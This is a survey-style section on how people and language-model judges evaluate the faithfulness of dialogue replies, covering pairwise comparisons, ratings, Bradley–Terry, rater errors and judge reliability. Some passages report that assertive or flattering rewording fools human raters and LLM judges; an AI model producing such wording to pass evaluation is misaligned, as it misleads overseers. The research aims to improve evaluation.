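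## Rating one reply or comparing two in dialogue evaluation

Dialogue researchers mostly use comparisons to judge fluency, interest or general preference, but *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations* also had raters compare replies on faithfulness. Its method, REM, repairs replies after a system has written them. An automatic measure first estimates how well the grounding knowledge supports a reply, from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.5, a language model trained to pick out the names in the knowledge rewrites the reply.

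Raters then compared the original and rewritten replies on fluency, paraphrasing and factual correctness. The questionnaire defined a factually correct reply as one that is consistent with the knowledge and adds no facts beyond it, which is the same as faithfulness. The three sets of 100 pairs came from Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and FoCus, a collection of conversations about landmarks.

The rewritten replies won most of the comparisons on every question and in every dataset. On FoCus they won or tied every comparison. They did worst on CMU-DoG, where people often chat about films without using the knowledge. The paper doesn't report how many raters there were or how well they agreed.

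The comparison included only original replies that scored below 0.5, which made it easier for the rewritten versions to win. One of the original replies from FoCus reads "National for Per Arts in opened 2007." The rewritten version gives the full name of Beijing's National Center for the Performing Arts and the year it opened, and says it is the largest theatre complex in Asia. Any rater would prefer this version on all three questions.

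Because of this selection, the wins also don't reflect a system's replies as a whole. On Wizard of Wikipedia, replies from the language model BART already averaged 0.84 on the automatic measure, and REM raised the average only to 0.87. On FoCus, the average rose from 0.60 to 0.83. REM could win a high share of comparisons among the worst replies whether the overall average rose a little or a lot.

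### A win between two unsupported replies

A pair of replies from CMU-DoG shows how little a win in an A/B comparison can mean. The grounding knowledge is part of the plot of a superhero film, in which the villain Loki takes an object called the Tesseract and enslaves several people with his scepter. The original reply recommends "the avengers 2 and 3". The rewritten reply repeats the recommendation, adds that these films "are really good as well", and asks what the user thought of the scene where Loki takes the Tesseract.

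Most raters would probably choose the rewritten reply because it at least uses the plot. But the knowledge contains nothing about the sequels or their quality. Neither reply is fully supported, and the rewritten one adds an unsupported claim. The comparison would still count as one win for REM, exactly as it would if REM had removed every unsupported claim.

Judging by the automatic scores, this pair does not seem unusual. REM raised BART's average score on CMU-DoG from 0.26 to 0.40, which is still low enough for REM to flag a reply for repair.

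Raters can agree very well on which of two answers is more faithful when the difference is large. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes WikiEval, a set of questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages. Two annotators chose the more faithful of two answers to each question and agreed 95% of the time. GPT-3.5 had written one answer with the source text and the other without it, so the choice was usually easy. Dialogue researchers still use such comparisons. For *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025), five annotators chose the better reply on naturalness, engagingness and faithfulness.

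None of these studies tested whether comparing replies works better than rating them. The dialogue studies that did test this measured qualities other than faithfulness, and they reached different conclusions.

### Three pairs of chatbots

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of chatbots a rater sees and the amount of text the rater judges at once. Crowdworkers chatted with a system for six turns. In the single-model version, they marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting during the chat, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on the same qualities. In the per-turn comparison, they saw replies from two different systems at every turn and picked one, which then became part of the conversation. In the per-conversation comparison, raters read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker.

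The researchers compared the main system, BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants: the same model without its minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version without the final training on dialogue datasets. They expected BlenderBot to be better than all three, so they treated a higher win rate for BlenderBot as a sign that a method was more sensitive. For the single-model ratings, they repeatedly drew one random rating of BlenderBot and one of a variant, and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher.

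The table gives the lowest and highest win rates across the questions about preference, humanness and interest. The per-conversation comparisons are of chats between people and the systems.

| What differed | Comparison per turn | Comparison per conversation | Single-model, per turn | Single-model, per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 74–84% | 77–85% | 52–60% | 58–65% |
| Model size | 49–55% | 56–61% | 52–59% | 60–66% |
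| Dialogue training | 85–93% | 54–70% | 60–64% | 70–73% |

A different method worked best for each pair of models. Differences in length are obvious when two replies or conversations are side by side. Someone in the middle of a conversation easily notices a reply that makes no sense in context, which may be why per-turn comparison did so well at detecting the lack of dialogue training. The effect of model size was small with every method, and ratings of whole conversations detected it best.

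The 93% is less impressive than it looks because of how wins were counted. Smith and colleagues counted a conversation as a win if BlenderBot won more of its turns than the other system, and they left out the first turn because this separated the systems better. On preference, BlenderBot won 82% of the remaining turns in the dialogue-training comparison. Taking a majority vote over five turns raises a preference of that size to a much higher win rate, and the per-conversation comparison didn't use such a vote.

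Workers who chose the longer replies often gave reasons that included words such as "information" and "detailed". Longer replies have more room for invented claims, so if comparing two replies draws workers' attention to length, it could favour a system that hallucinates more.

### What the hours bought

Per-turn comparisons took workers 5.73 hours on average for each pair of systems and each question, and per-conversation comparisons took 6.03 hours. Single-model ratings took 4.39 hours per system and covered all three questions and both kinds of judgment. Comparing two systems on three questions therefore took about 17 hours with per-turn comparisons, 18 hours with per-conversation comparisons, and 9 hours with ratings.

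The time gap between comparing and rating widens as researchers add systems. Four systems form six pairs, so comparing every pair per turn on three questions would take about 103 hours at the same rate, while rating all four took less than 18. These totals don't reflect equal precision, because the methods produced different numbers of judgments. Smith and colleagues also estimated the hours needed for a statistically significant result, and those estimates roughly followed the pattern of the win rates.

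However, ratings depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different workers were available on different days. Smith and colleagues therefore had workers rate all four systems at the same time. The difference between an average of 3.7 in one study and 3.4 in another may reflect the workers as much as the systems, even if both studies use the same question and scale.

The whole-conversation ratings also varied more within the study. When the researchers divided the data into 45-minute blocks of work, their win rates had a standard deviation of 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 6 to 9 points for comparisons of conversations each system had held with itself.

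### How many differences each method detected

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, judged comparison much less favourably. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, with about 15 chatbot replies in each conversation. Paid annotators who had not taken part judged the conversations in four ways. They rated whole conversations from 1 to 5, rated individual replies from 1 to 5, or chose between two whole conversations, each time on eight qualities such as relevance, consistency and informativeness. In the fourth method, ABC-Eval, they marked whether each reply showed any of 16 specific behaviours, such as contradicting itself or ignoring the user.

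Four chatbots form six pairs, so there could be up to six differences for each quality or behaviour. The comparisons covered only 32 pairs of conversations for each pair of chatbots, so the researchers cut the data for the other methods to 32 conversations per chatbot. The table gives the total number of differences that were significant at the 0.05 level.

| Method | Differences detected | Median time |
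|---|---|---|
| Comparing two conversations | 6 of 48 | 4.4 minutes per pair |
| Rating a conversation | 18 of 48 | 2.8 minutes |
| Rating each reply | 26 of 48 | 19.9 minutes |
| Labelling behaviours | 53 of 96 | 25.6 minutes |

Ratings of whole conversations detected more differences than comparisons did for seven of the eight qualities, and the same number for overall quality. Even if the chatbots had been identical, 48 tests would produce two or three significant results by chance, so six significant results is a very poor total.

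Labelling behaviours was about as sensitive on average as rating each reply, detecting 55% of possible differences compared with 54%. It did better in particular areas, such as self-contradiction, where the label detected five differences and ratings of consistency detected two. For relevance, rating each reply did slightly better. Finch and colleagues recommend a smaller set of labels that takes 15.2 minutes per conversation, which is faster than rating each reply on all eight qualities.

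The labels for factual knowledge were among the most sensitive. One label, for replies that invent or misstate encyclopedic or expert knowledge, detected all six differences, and another, for replies that use such knowledge accurately, detected five. The study did not label failures to use knowledge, although a low share of accurate use would suggest them. Of the eight qualities, informativeness is the closest to these labels. For informativeness, ratings of each reply detected four differences, ratings of conversations detected two, and comparisons detected one.

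Informativeness is not the same as accuracy, so this contrast partly reflects the different questions asked, as well as the different methods. The two labels also concern factuality, not faithfulness to a supplied passage. Still, the results suggest that a narrow question about errors in individual replies can distinguish systems that look alike on a general question.

### Was it a fair test of comparison?

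The methods used the same number of conversations, but comparisons gave less information because each one reduced two conversations to a single choice and didn't record how much better one was. With 32 pairs and no ties, a chatbot had to win at least 23 comparisons, or 72%, to count as significantly better.

Suppose annotators' impressions of two chatbots differ by half a standard deviation on average. With 32 ratings of each chatbot, a t-test would detect the difference about half of the time. With 32 comparisons that each record only which of two such impressions is higher, a test would detect it about 22% of the time. Comparing could still be more sensitive if seeing both conversations made annotators' impressions more consistent, by enough to make up for this loss.

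Methods that judge each reply had the advantage of producing more judgments. With 32 conversations of 15 replies, each chatbot received about 480 judgments per label. If the tests treated these judgments as independent, they overstated the evidence, because replies in the same conversation share a user and a topic.

Comparing the methods on equal numbers of conversations also ignores the difference in annotation time. In the time it takes to label one conversation with the recommended set, annotators could rate about five conversations or compare three or four pairs. A larger sample would have helped both of these faster methods. People would still have to hold the extra conversations, which took about eight minutes each in this study, but knowledge-grounded evaluations usually avoid this step by taking existing conversations from a dataset.

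In Finch and colleagues' first pilot study, annotators handled four to nine labels at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18. The researchers then divided the work into smaller tasks with one to four related labels. Among graduate-level annotators, who took part in both rounds, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50. For the main study, annotators had to practise on three conversations with feedback and pass a test on the third. So few Mechanical Turk workers passed that the researchers used annotators from another company, Surge HQ.

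### Scores relative to a human reply

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, got the best results from continuous scores. They used 50 Reddit conversations, each with replies from three systems and one from a person. Four groups of 40 Mechanical Turk workers judged the replies' readability and coherence, each group using a different method. The first rated replies from 1 to 6, and the second ranked them from best to worst, which the researchers call best-worst scaling. The third gave each reply a number from 0 to 999, after seeing the human reply with a score of 100. The fourth did the same, but the human reply's score came from an automatic formula and varied between conversations.

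The table shows agreement measured by an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. The last column shows how closely readability and coherence scores followed each other.

| Design | Agreement, readability | Agreement, coherence | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, 1 to 6 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Ranking | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Number, human reply fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
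| Number, human reply scored by formula | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The design that set the human reply at 100 did best, although its 0.95 for readability is the only figure here that the paper marks as not significant at the 0.001 level. The other continuous design was hardly better than ranking for coherence. Both continuous designs took workers about 43 minutes, compared with 33 for the ratings and the ranking.

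The six-point ratings were weak mostly because some workers were consistently stricter or more lenient than others. On a second version of the correlation, which ignores such differences, the ratings reached 0.75 for readability and 0.83 for coherence, at least as high as the ranking. These differences matter less if every worker judges every system.

The study can't show that continuous scores themselves caused the improvement, because both continuous designs also supplied a score for the human reply. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest that this score may have influenced the workers, and the last column supports this. With a reference score, workers gave similar scores for readability and coherence, so some of the agreement may come from a general impression of how each reply compares with the human one. That would be a poor basis for judging faithfulness, which raters need to keep separate from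 relevance and fluency.

The human reply would also be an unreliable reference, because many human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contain unsupported content. If such a reply had a faithfulness score of 100, a fully supported reply would need a score above 100, which workers would have no reason to expect.

### Users' ratings and experts' comparisons

In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu (2020) argue for comparing conversations because people judge things relative to one another. Someone rating conversations has to keep the same standard from one to the next, while someone comparing two only needs to decide which is better.

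Their data came from customers who talked to Gunrock, a chatbot that won Amazon's Alexa Prize in 2018. At the end of the conversation, each customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to it again. The researchers took 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films. Customers gave 44% of these a 5. An expert reviewed 50 of those and rated 27 of them 4 or lower.

Two researchers then compared about 400 pairs of conversations and judged after which one a user would be more likely to come back. They could also answer "cannot tell", and the study discarded those pairs. The researchers agreed closely (kappa 0.83), but in roughly a third of the pairs, customers had given the other conversation a higher rating. When two ratings were one point apart, the researchers preferred the lower-rated conversation 45% of the time, so a one-point difference barely predicted their choice. When the ratings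 were four points apart, they preferred the lower-rated conversation 16% of the time.

This is good evidence against relying on customers' ratings of single conversations, but weaker evidence against rating in general. The customers were untrained and rated their own conversations, while the experts were trained and read other people's. To isolate the effect of comparison, the same experts would also have had to rate the conversations one at a time. The experts may also have been wrong when they disagreed with customers about whether those customers would return.

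Liang and colleagues accept that many noisy ratings can still show which of two systems is better on average. But they wanted to find a single chatbot's bad conversations, which is harder.

### Why the verdicts differ

How similar the systems were explains some of the disagreement. Smith and colleagues deliberately used similar systems, and the best method depended on how those systems differed. Similarity also mattered in the study by Tang and colleagues, where the summaries were closely matched.

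The amount of text matters too. Finch and colleagues' annotators compared two 30-turn conversations, with different users and often different topics, and had to combine many strengths and weaknesses into one choice. Smith and colleagues' workers could compare two replies to the same message. Faithfulness studies usually resemble Smith and colleagues' setup, since both systems reply to the same conversation and often receive the same grounding knowledge. The poor results for comparison in ABC-Eval therefore don't show that comparing single replies on faithfulness would fail.

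Untrained customers need a second text for comparison more than trained experts with written criteria do, because they have no other standard for judging a conversation. ABC-Eval included rater training, so some of its success may come from that training and its narrow definitions.

The most important difference for faithfulness is which quality raters judge. A conversation can nearly always be more interesting, so one of two conversations is usually more interesting than the other, but two fully supported replies are equally faithful. Asking about overall quality is also a poor substitute for asking whether a reply is supported. In Finch and colleagues' data, the labels for factual knowledge poorly predicted users' overall ratings of a conversation, so a system could invent facts without losing many comparisons.

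### The Bradley–Terry model

When researchers have comparisons among several systems, they often combine them with the **Bradley–Terry model**, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a positive number, called its strength. If *a* is the strength of system A and *b* is the strength of system B, then:

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 60 of 100. If C's strength is 1, B's must be 1.5, because 1.5/(1.5 + 1) is 0.6. A's must be 1.5 times B's, or 2.25. The model then predicts that A would beat C 2.25/(2.25 + 1), or about 69%, of the time, although nobody has compared them. When every pair has been compared, software looks for the strengths that make all the results most probable.

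The model assumes that one number per system is enough. If C beat A in most comparisons, no set of strengths could fit all three results. This can happen when raters use different standards for different pairs, for example if they prefer A to B for its accuracy but C to A for its detail.

The same formula works for single texts. Liang and colleagues trained a program to give each conversation a score, which corresponds to the logarithm of a strength. If two conversations have scores *u* and *v*, the chance that the first is better is 1/(1 + e^(*v* − *u*)). The program's choices matched the experts' on 89.2% of the test pairs.

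Only the ratios between strengths affect the predictions. Strengths of 22.5, 15 and 10 would fit the example just as well as 2.25, 1.5 and 1, so the strengths don't measure how good any system is in absolute terms.

### Why a win rate can't give a hallucination rate

Suppose raters always prefer a supported reply to one with a hallucination, and choose at random when both replies are supported or both are not. Let *p* be the share of A's replies that contain a hallucination and *q* the share of B's. If hallucinations in the two systems' replies are independent, then:

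P(A beats B) = 1/2 + (*q* − *p*)/2

The result depends only on the difference between the two rates. The table applies this to the three systems from the Bradley–Terry example, with two very different sets of hallucination rates.

| Comparison | Bradley–Terry | A 0%, B 20%, C 40% | A 60%, B 80%, C 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B beats C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A beats C | 69% | 70% | 70% |

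Raters comparing replies would produce the same wins and losses whether the best system never hallucinates or hallucinates in most of its replies. More comparisons would only make the win rates more precise.

Even when raters can mark ties, A/B comparisons may not show how often each system hallucinates. If system A never hallucinates and system B does so 20% of the time, A will on average win 20 of 100 comparisons and tie the other 80. The expected result is the same if A hallucinates 80% of the time and B always does, but the ties are then between two unsupported replies instead of two supported ones.

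Letting raters also answer "both" or "neither", as Ji and colleagues did for fluency, would separate these cases. For faithfulness, "both" would mean that both replies are fully supported. The share of A's replies that are fully supported is then the share of "A" answers plus the share of "both" answers, which is 100% in the first case and 20% in the second.

With these options, raters in effect label each reply as supported or unsupported, and those labels determine which reply wins. A separate comparison would still be useful when neither reply is supported, because inventing a date may be much less serious than inventing a life story.

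## What human raters miss, and language models as raters

Grades, labels and comparisons all depend on the rater noticing unsupported content. Checking every claim in a reply takes effort, so tired or hurried raters may instead report their immediate impression of whether it sounds right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by changing the tone of machine-written responses.

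### Confident wording hides errors

Five language models of the time wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The three researchers gave them hidden instructions to write normally, cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in complex ones, which produced 1,500 responses. Workers from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, answered yes/no questions about errors in each response. An "inconsistency" was a misrepresentation of something in the request, which is roughly an intrinsic hallucination. A factual error was a false statement about the world, and workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused the request.

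| Tone | Inconsistency, workers | Inconsistency, researchers | Factual error, workers | Factual error, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

When the text had a normal tone, workers reported a third as many inconsistencies as the researchers did and about a fifth as many factual errors. When the tone was assertive, they reported 13% as many inconsistencies and 9% as many factual errors.

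The researchers' percentages fit samples of 48 to 59 responses per tone. For example, 15.2% is 9 out of 59 and 19.3% is 11 out of 57, so the apparent rise in real inconsistencies is a difference of two responses. It is more certain that workers under-reported inconsistencies, because the 95% Wilson interval for 9 out of 59 runs from 8% to 27%, above the 5.0% that workers reported. The researchers knew what they were testing and could presumably recognise an assertive response, so their labels are not neutral either, as they acknowledge.

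Combining several workers' answers can make the shortfall worse, because voting removes stray mistakes but also discards errors that only one careful worker noticed. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the most common of four answers and counted a tie as half an error. They used a similar procedure in the second. Under the first procedure, if each worker independently notices an error 20% of the time, the combined label registers it only about 10% of the time.

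### How little errors affect overall scores

The first experiment covered 900 responses. One group of workers marked ten kinds of error, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while inconsistencies and factual errors lowered it much less. Rarity can't explain this difference, because workers marked inconsistencies in about 6% of responses and refusals in only 2%.

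People may not mind such errors, or they may not notice them. The second explanation must be at least partly right, since workers who were looking for errors missed most of them. Anybody can notice tone, and in the second experiment, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although good responses may also sound more assertive.

Raters' general impressions of a response also affect their answers to specific questions. The researchers sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different request. Workers marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses, although being irrelevant did not make their statements about the world any less true. A supported reply that ignores the user could lose points for faithfulness in the same way.

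### Crowd workers and trained raters

Other studies also found large gaps between crowd workers and more careful raters, but not always in the same direction. The table shows the share of texts that each group judged unfaithful.

| Texts | Crowd workers | Trained raters or researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in a normal tone (Hosking and colleagues) | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Story summaries (Subbiah and colleagues) | 3% | 36% (freelancers), 55% (researchers) |
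| Human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia (Dziri and colleagues) | 74.4% | 62.0% |

The crowd workers in the last row had some training and looked specifically for unsupported content. The errors were also easier to see, because many were opinions or personal remarks. A rater can spot "I love surfing" without checking anything, but has to go back to the story to spot a changed detail in its summary. What raters catch therefore depends less on whether they are crowd workers than on their training, the question they are asked and the kind of error.

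### When ratings and rankings conflict

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two ways of judging the same replies from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. People either rated each reply from 1 to 7 for overall quality, including accuracy, or chose the better of two, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into preferences and compared the results for 500 pairs.

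| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One method gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The methods gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and rankings disagree in about 60% of cases, but most of these conflicts involve a tie. Ordinary differences between people could also produce conflicts on this scale. When the researchers compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, all using the comparison method, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side chose "equal". Under the same rule, ratings and rankings agree 63.1% of the time (40.6 + 45.0/2). The two figures may combine different numbers of raters, but changing the method seems to have affected agreement about as much as changing the person.

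The paper's explanation is also unsettled. According to the abstract, people rating replies favour dense ones, while people comparing replies favour accurate ones. But in one of the paper's worked examples, the people comparing replies preferred the denser one, and the people rating them marked it down.

The choice of method affected which system looked best. The researchers trained one program on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained program improved Alpaca's win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained program improved it by 5.3. When people used ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained program and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. That 0.7-point gap is negligible on 553 instructions, so ratings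 did not meaningfully reverse the order, but they did not show the advantage that looked large in the comparisons.

### Why good systems all score near the top

Even for Alpaca, a weak model by current standards, about 80% of the ratings were above 4 out of 7, and many were 7. As systems improve, more replies deserve the top grade, and the remaining flaws are harder to see. The differences between systems then become smaller than the raters' mistakes.

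Suppose raters notice a third of unfaithful replies, as they did for inconsistencies in the normal tone, and wrongly flag 2% of faithful ones. If *p* is the true share of unfaithful replies, then:

share flagged = *p*/3 + 0.02 × (1 − *p*)

The table compares two pairs of systems, and in each pair one system hallucinates twice as often as the other. A flagged reply gets a 3 on a four-point scale and every other reply gets a 4. The last column shows the number of replies per system needed to detect the difference with 80% power.

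| True shares | Shares flagged | Average grades | Flags that are real errors | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 8.3% and 5.1% | 3.92 and 3.95 | 81% and 65% | about 1,000 |
| 2% and 1% | 2.6% and 2.3% | 3.97 and 3.98 | 25% and 14% | about 38,000 |

Perfect raters would need about 200 replies for one pair of systems and 2,300 for the other. Most flags for the better pair are false alarms, so two raters will rarely flag the same reply and their agreement will be low. If the remaining errors are also subtler, raters will notice fewer than a third of them and the figures will get worse.

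### Language models given the same questions

Many researchers now give the rating question to a language model, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. A model can check thousands of replies without getting tired. But it can still miss subtle errors, as *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) found when two models judged texts written from small sets of facts. People had labelled 110 texts each from T5-Large, an older model trained for the task, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a much newer one.

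| System | Errors marked by people | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 14 | found 11, with 10 other flags (kappa 0.56) | found 11, with 3 other flags (kappa 0.75) |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9 | found 1, with 5 other flags (kappa 0.07) | found 0, with 2 other flags (kappa −0.03) |

The study concludes that the judges agree where there are real errors and flag false ones where there are none. But people marked nine errors in the newer system's texts, and the judges missed almost all of them. The number of marked errors fell only from 14 to 9, so rarity alone can't explain the sharp drop in agreement. Either the newer system's errors were much harder to detect or some of the nine were not errors, and agreement scores can't show which.

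### Are models more easily swayed when they compare?

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, researchers took pairs of chatbot replies and rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its content. Four Llama and Qwen models then judged the pairs again. The rewritten reply now won about 35% of the time when the models compared the two replies directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each reply separately from 1 to 7.

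A coarse scale can look robust only because it is insensitive, since a judge that gave every reply a 7 would never change its preference. When two replies were equally good, the models gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A better test used pairs in which the worse reply broke one, two or three formatting instructions that a program could check. When the researchers made the worse reply more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. Scoring stayed accurate, so the models' scores were not merely insensitive. However, checking whether a passage supports a claim is harder than counting paragraphs, and nobody ran this test on faithfulness.

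*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research in which both people and models were more biased towards length and tone when comparing replies than when scoring them. It adds that scoring is more vulnerable to replies designed to fool the judge.

Models also give conflicting scores and comparisons, as Bansal's raters did. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found conflicts in 23.3% of pairs judged by Llama-3.1-70B, again counting it as a conflict when one method gave a tie and the other a winner. They attribute the conflicts to the five-point scale, because two replies of different quality can both get a 4. In their method, the model scores on a finer scale, and the possible scores are averaged, weighted by their probabilities. This reduced conflicts to 14.9%, probably in part because these averages rarely tie.

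In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two GPT-4-family models compared 29 pairs of replies 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict, and for over a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% did. The two sets of replies averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so these models' scores were also concentrated near the top of the scale.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistency is a poor measure of a judge's quality, because it occurs mostly on close pairs, which matter least for ranking systems. That is a fair defence of using models to rank systems that differ clearly, but not of using them to measure a hallucination rate, in which every reply counts equally.

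### Item response theory

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. **Item response theory** estimates a student's ability from answers to questions that differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones. Here a reply takes the place of the student, and differently worded prompts take the place of the questions. The method has five steps:

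1. Make three altered copies of the judge's prompt, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms.
2. Have the model score every reply with all four versions.
3. Fit the **graded response model**, P(score ≥ *k*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*ₖ))). *θ* is the reply's quality, which is the same for all versions. Each version has its own *α*, which is how sharply it separates good replies from bad ones, and its own cutpoints *β*ₖ. This is close to the cumulative model for human grades, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one.
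4. Check consistency with two numbers. *C*ᵥ measures how much the spread of quality within each score changes from one version of the prompt to another, and should be at most 0.1. The reliability *ρ* is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates, and should be at least 0.7.
5. Estimate *θ* from human ratings too, and compare the two sets of estimates.

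Choi and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task was to decide, yes or no, whether replies from TopicalChat were grounded in a given fact. Reliability was between 0.70 and 0.73 for every model. Only GPT-4o and Llama-4 Maverick passed both tests, with a *C*ᵥ of 0.07 and 0.10, while Qwen3-235B had a *C*ᵥ of 0.30. The gap in estimated quality between replies judged grounded and ungrounded was about 2.4 to 2.5 times as wide for the models as for people. Choi and colleagues interpret this as the models exaggerating differences in quality.

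The reliability threshold of 0.70 is a poor fit for a yes/no question. The model assumes that *θ* follows a standard normal distribution, and dividing such a distribution in two accounts for at most 2/π, or 64%, of its variance. A judge that gave the same answer with all four prompts would therefore have a reliability of at most about 0.64 and fail the test. Reliability can exceed 0.70 only if some answers change with the wording. The maximum for a consistent judge is even lower when yes and no answers are not equally common. It would be about 0.22 if the judge said yes to 95% of replies, which may explain why the question of whether replies were understandable had the lowest reliability in the study.

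The results of a revised prompt fit this explanation. The prompt gave judges detailed instructions, including one to mark down unsupported claims, and had them write out their reasoning before rating. Llama-4 Maverick's *C*ᵥ on groundedness improved from 0.10 to 0.03, but its reliability fell from 0.71 to 0.62.

The wider gap may have a similar cause. One model's answers to four nearly identical prompts, with randomness turned off, will usually be more consistent than answers from several people. This consistency pushes the estimates for the two groups of replies further apart, whether or not the answers are right.

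The original prompt also asked only whether a reply "uses that fact". The album reply about Elvis could pass because it uses the passage's date, even though it then invents a record. The published template has places for the conversation and the reply but no separate place for the fact, so the judges could not have checked the reply against it unless the conversation text included it.

### Learning to match human ratings

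*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) combined word overlap, model judges and other automatic measures into a single score. A learning algorithm weighted the measures to match human faithfulness ratings from 1 to 5. Each task had 100 human judgments. Raters compared answers and summaries with reference texts, not with a passage supplied to a dialogue system.

| Task | Best single measure | Combined measure |
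|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Summaries of a conversation | 0.578 | 0.581 |

The figures are correlations with the human ratings. Only the improvement for long answers is large. The combined measure's correlations come from a held-out part of the data, while those for the single measures match the figures for the full set, so the two columns probably cover different replies. With so few judgments, a difference of 0.046 could easily be due to chance.

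A higher correlation with human ratings is an improvement only where those ratings are right. For the questions about a conversation, the algorithm gave word overlap the largest weight, at 29.5%. The raters may have relied on familiar words, as in the Google study, and if so, the algorithm learned the same shortcut from them.

### Validating judges against flawed ratings

Researchers usually validate a model judge by how well it agrees with people, but people's ratings have the faults that a better judge should avoid. In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, 15 are unfaithful. Human raters flag five of the 15 and nothing else, which is close to what Hosking's workers did with the normal tone. Three model judges then label the same replies.

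| Judge | Unfaithful replies found | Agreement with raters | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every unfaithful reply | 15 of 15 | 90% | 0.46 |
| Flags the same five as the raters | 5 of 15 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Never flags anything | 0 of 15 | 95% | 0.00 |

The perfect judge has the lowest percentage agreement with the raters. Kappa is low for the judge that flags nothing, but it is still higher for the judge that misses the same errors as the raters than for the perfect one. Training a judge to match these ratings would teach it to miss ten errors.

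Researchers can instead validate judges against adjudicated expert labels. Several trained people check each text, then examine their disagreements and settle on one label. This would help in the example above, because experts who found 14 of the 15 errors would rank the three judges correctly.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested model judges against the human labels in FaithBench. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting, reached a balanced accuracy of 84%, which is the average of the share of hallucinated texts it caught and the share of faithful texts it passed. It tended to flag too few hallucinations. The paper also reports mistakes in the FaithBench labels, and the annotators had often disagreed about borderline cases, so some of the 16-point shortfall may come from errors in the labels.

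Rechecking every case where judge and label differ would correct some of those mistakes, but not the errors that both missed. Some of the errors that the STORYSUMM freelancers missed were found only with suggestions from GPT-4. Such suggestions improve the labels but also make them depend partly on what a model can detect.

Careful labels on a small sample can also correct a larger set of ordinary ratings. If *s* is the share of unfaithful replies that raters flag and *f* is the share of faithful replies they flag by mistake, then:

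true share = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With 5% flagged, *s* = 0.30 and *f* = 0.005, the true share is about 15%. The correction works only if *s* is the same for the replies in the large set, and Hosking's results suggest it varies with tone. Workers reported 58% as many inconsistencies as the researchers in cautious responses, but only 13% in assertive ones. A correction based on a cautious system would make an assertive one look far more faithful than it is, so each system needs its own sample of expert labels.

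Planting known errors in supported replies avoids the circularity more completely, because the researchers already know the right answer. The formatting test in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* worked this way. But planted errors may be easier to spot than a system's own. The two judges that caught 11 of T5-Large's 14 errors would probably have done well on planted ones, yet they found at most one of Nemotron's nine.
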